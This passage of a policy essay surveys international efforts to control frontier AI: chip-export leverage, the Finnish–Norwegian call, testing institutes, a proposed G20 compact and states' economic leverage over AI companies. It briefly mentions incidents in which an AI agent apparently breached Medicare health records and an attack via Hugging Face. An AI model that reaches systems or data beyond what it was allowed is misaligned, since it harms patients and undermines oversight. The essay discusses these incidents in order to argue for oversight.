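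Belfield's plan has a good practical basis. He points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies each, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Exporters could therefore deny chips to a new competitor fairly easily. Restraining the United States would be much harder, because it designs most of the chips and would have to help run the system. The plan assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if they did not.

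### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Council's meeting on frontier AI, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much less ambitious proposal. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
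- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that twenty-two leaders, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, signed at the launch and that another country had joined by the next day. The first signatories included Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the first signatories, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, were elected members of the Security Council. No permanent member signed at the launch.

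Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the text is much vaguer and does not name a threshold, create an agency or bind anyone, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Guterres nevertheless urged UN members to explore the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

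The power to convene states might be the most useful part, because the signatories could use it without American or Chinese consent. They could agree to meet within days whenever a company announced a certain capability or an outside tester found one. They could then decide whether their own hospitals, banks and power companies should use the model. But a company might develop that capability in an internal model months before anyone outside knew.

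In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, made a more specific proposal for an international body that would set standards for containing models with dangerous hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted developers to cut such models off from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). This isolation would have addressed the failure behind the Hugging Face attack more directly than any of the three requests in the call.

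Companies can join international pledges even if their governments won't. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral joined President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked strong enforcement. The criticism is fair, but a public promise gives journalists and regulators a specific commitment to hold the companies to.

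### Testing institutes, the G20 and Geneva

Unlike the call, the network of government AI testing institutes includes the United States. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to a UK government press release.

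The network's new name reflects its narrower work. Members compare methods of testing models, and in July 2026 the network published advice on best practice for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The American institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST, said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Still, shared methods would help any later treaty, because governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure them.

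China is not a member of the network, but both it and the United States belong to the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at the summit that Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he proposed four safeguards, which are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute was expected to publish draft technical standards for other members to discuss.

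Burnham gave Parliament a technical argument for urgency on 30 November 2026. He cited a letter in which the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the summit.

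The G20 has no binding powers and normally works by consensus, so Trump could weaken the compact or refuse to sign it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Some leaders at American AI companies want stronger rules than Trump does. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's proposal. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress for mandatory audits and a power to block dangerous releases, and that Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed his plan as a way for large companies to burden smaller rivals.

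Switzerland is due to host the next international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to release models whose risks they could not keep within limits. Switzerland could ask an independent group to report on whether those companies had kept their promises. It cannot count on governments to go further, since the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in 2025.

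### Leverage over the companies

Coalitions mostly depend on persuasion, but some of their members could also make it expensive for a company to ignore them, because the company needs their customers, machines or electricity.

| Source of leverage | Who holds it | What it could compel | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a large market | European Union | Testing, incident reports and changes to models sold there | American tariffs or limits on chip exports; companies withhold products |
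| Parliamentary and regulatory inquiries | Australia, and most states where a company has staff or assets | Evidence and testimony within the country | Companies cut services or investment |
| Critical minerals | DRC, Indonesia, Chile | Higher prices or local processing | Buyers find other suppliers; loss of aid or security support |
| Chip-making equipment and parts | Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea | Slower growth in the supply of AI chips | The United States withholds components; China blocks exports |
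| Data-centre sites and power | UAE, Norway, Canada, Malaysia | Inspections and safety conditions at the site | Companies build elsewhere; the United States refuses chip licences |

**Market access.** The European Union has the strongest legal tool. Under its AI Act of 2024, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also order them to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

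These duties apply to American companies without American consent. A developer may also find it cheaper to run one set of tests for every customer than a separate set for Europe, which would benefit people elsewhere too. But the Act generally leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far it covers an accident with an unreleased model in an American laboratory. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, which seems too confident.

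Retaliation is a serious possibility. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. Europe buys most of its advanced AI chips from American firms, so such limits would hurt its developers. Companies can also withhold their products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its AI models out of Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules. Withholding a dangerous model would reduce the risk to European users, but European businesses would lose access to it and press their governments to relax the rules.

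**Inquiries.** Australia's parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI is a more modest tool. A committee of the Australian parliament can summon people and documents within Australia, question witnesses in public and recommend new laws. It has no practical way to force an engineer in San Francisco to testify. OpenAI still has reasons to cooperate, since it wants Australian government customers and agreed in December 2025 with the Australian company NextDC to plan a large data centre in Sydney. If the inquiry obtained the agent's logs, other governments could learn a lot about how the Medicare breach happened.

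In February 2021, when Australia was about to make platforms pay for news, Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week, and the government amended its bill before passing it. OpenAI could respond in a similar way by threatening to withdraw a service or cancel the Sydney project, although this would look bad for a company accused of getting into public health records.

Mineral exporters have less leverage over AI than ministers' speeches suggest. When the DRC suspended cobalt exports in 2025, prices rose sharply. The country is also the largest producer of tantalum, which is more closely linked to AI than cobalt is because it is used in the capacitors of computer servers. But rebels took one of the DRC's main tantalum mines, at Rubaya, in 2024. The government has also been offering the United States access to minerals in return for help with security, and it would risk losing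 that help if it cut off American buyers. A mineral exporter can reasonably bargain for factories or training, but is unlikely to change how OpenAI tests its agents.

**Chip-making equipment.** Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies essential chemicals and other equipment, German firms make the optics for ASML's machines, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory in AI chips. If the governments of these four countries acted together, they could slow the growth of computing power almost everywhere, including in the United States. The effect would take a year or more to appear, because they could not switch off the chips that companies already own.

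The Netherlands has refused licences to export ASML's most advanced machines to China, but it did so at American urging. Using the same power against American companies would be far riskier, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including the light source, and the United States could stop supplying them. China can retaliate too. In late 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports of the company's chips. European carmakers soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within weeks.

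**Data-centre sites.** A country that accepts a large AI data centre becomes a host state itself, with authority over what happens there. It could make the permit or electricity supply conditional on inspections, incident reports and a means of cutting the site off from the internet. The UAE, where OpenAI and its partners are building a very large site, has more bargaining power than most because it can offer money, land and energy together, but it needs American licences to import the chips. Companies can usually choose between several countries, so a state acting alone may drive the project to a neighbour with fewer conditions.

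### Middle powers and small states

Fairly few states have real leverage: the larger EU members acting through EU institutions, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, and, to a somewhat lesser degree, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Each has something that AI companies would find hard to replace. Several signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, but Japan and South Korea did not sign at its launch, and without them a coalition would control much less of the chip supply.

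These middle powers could probably get companies to test models before release, admit outside evaluators and report accidents, because complying would hurt a developer far less than losing the European market or a major data centre. But if they demanded that companies stop training more capable models, the companies and the American government might accept a trade war rather than comply. The threat would also work much less well on Chinese developers, who have a large market at home and could end up ahead if only American firms complied.

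Small states such as Barbados and Liberia cannot make a comparable threat. If Barbados banned a frontier model, its schools and businesses would lose a useful service, and the developer would lose very little revenue. Small states can gain some influence by acting as a group. The Caribbean Community or the African Union could write common conditions for government purchases of AI, so that a company had to satisfy dozens of customers at once. They could also accept European or British test results instead of paying for their own testing institute.

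Small states also need the middle powers to share incident reports with them. If Europe negotiates incident reporting only for itself, Liberia may never see a report about an AI agent that gets into a Liberian hospital's computer systems. The call's signatories have promised to include every region, and they could start by sending incident reports to any government whose people or systems were affected, whether or not it has signed.
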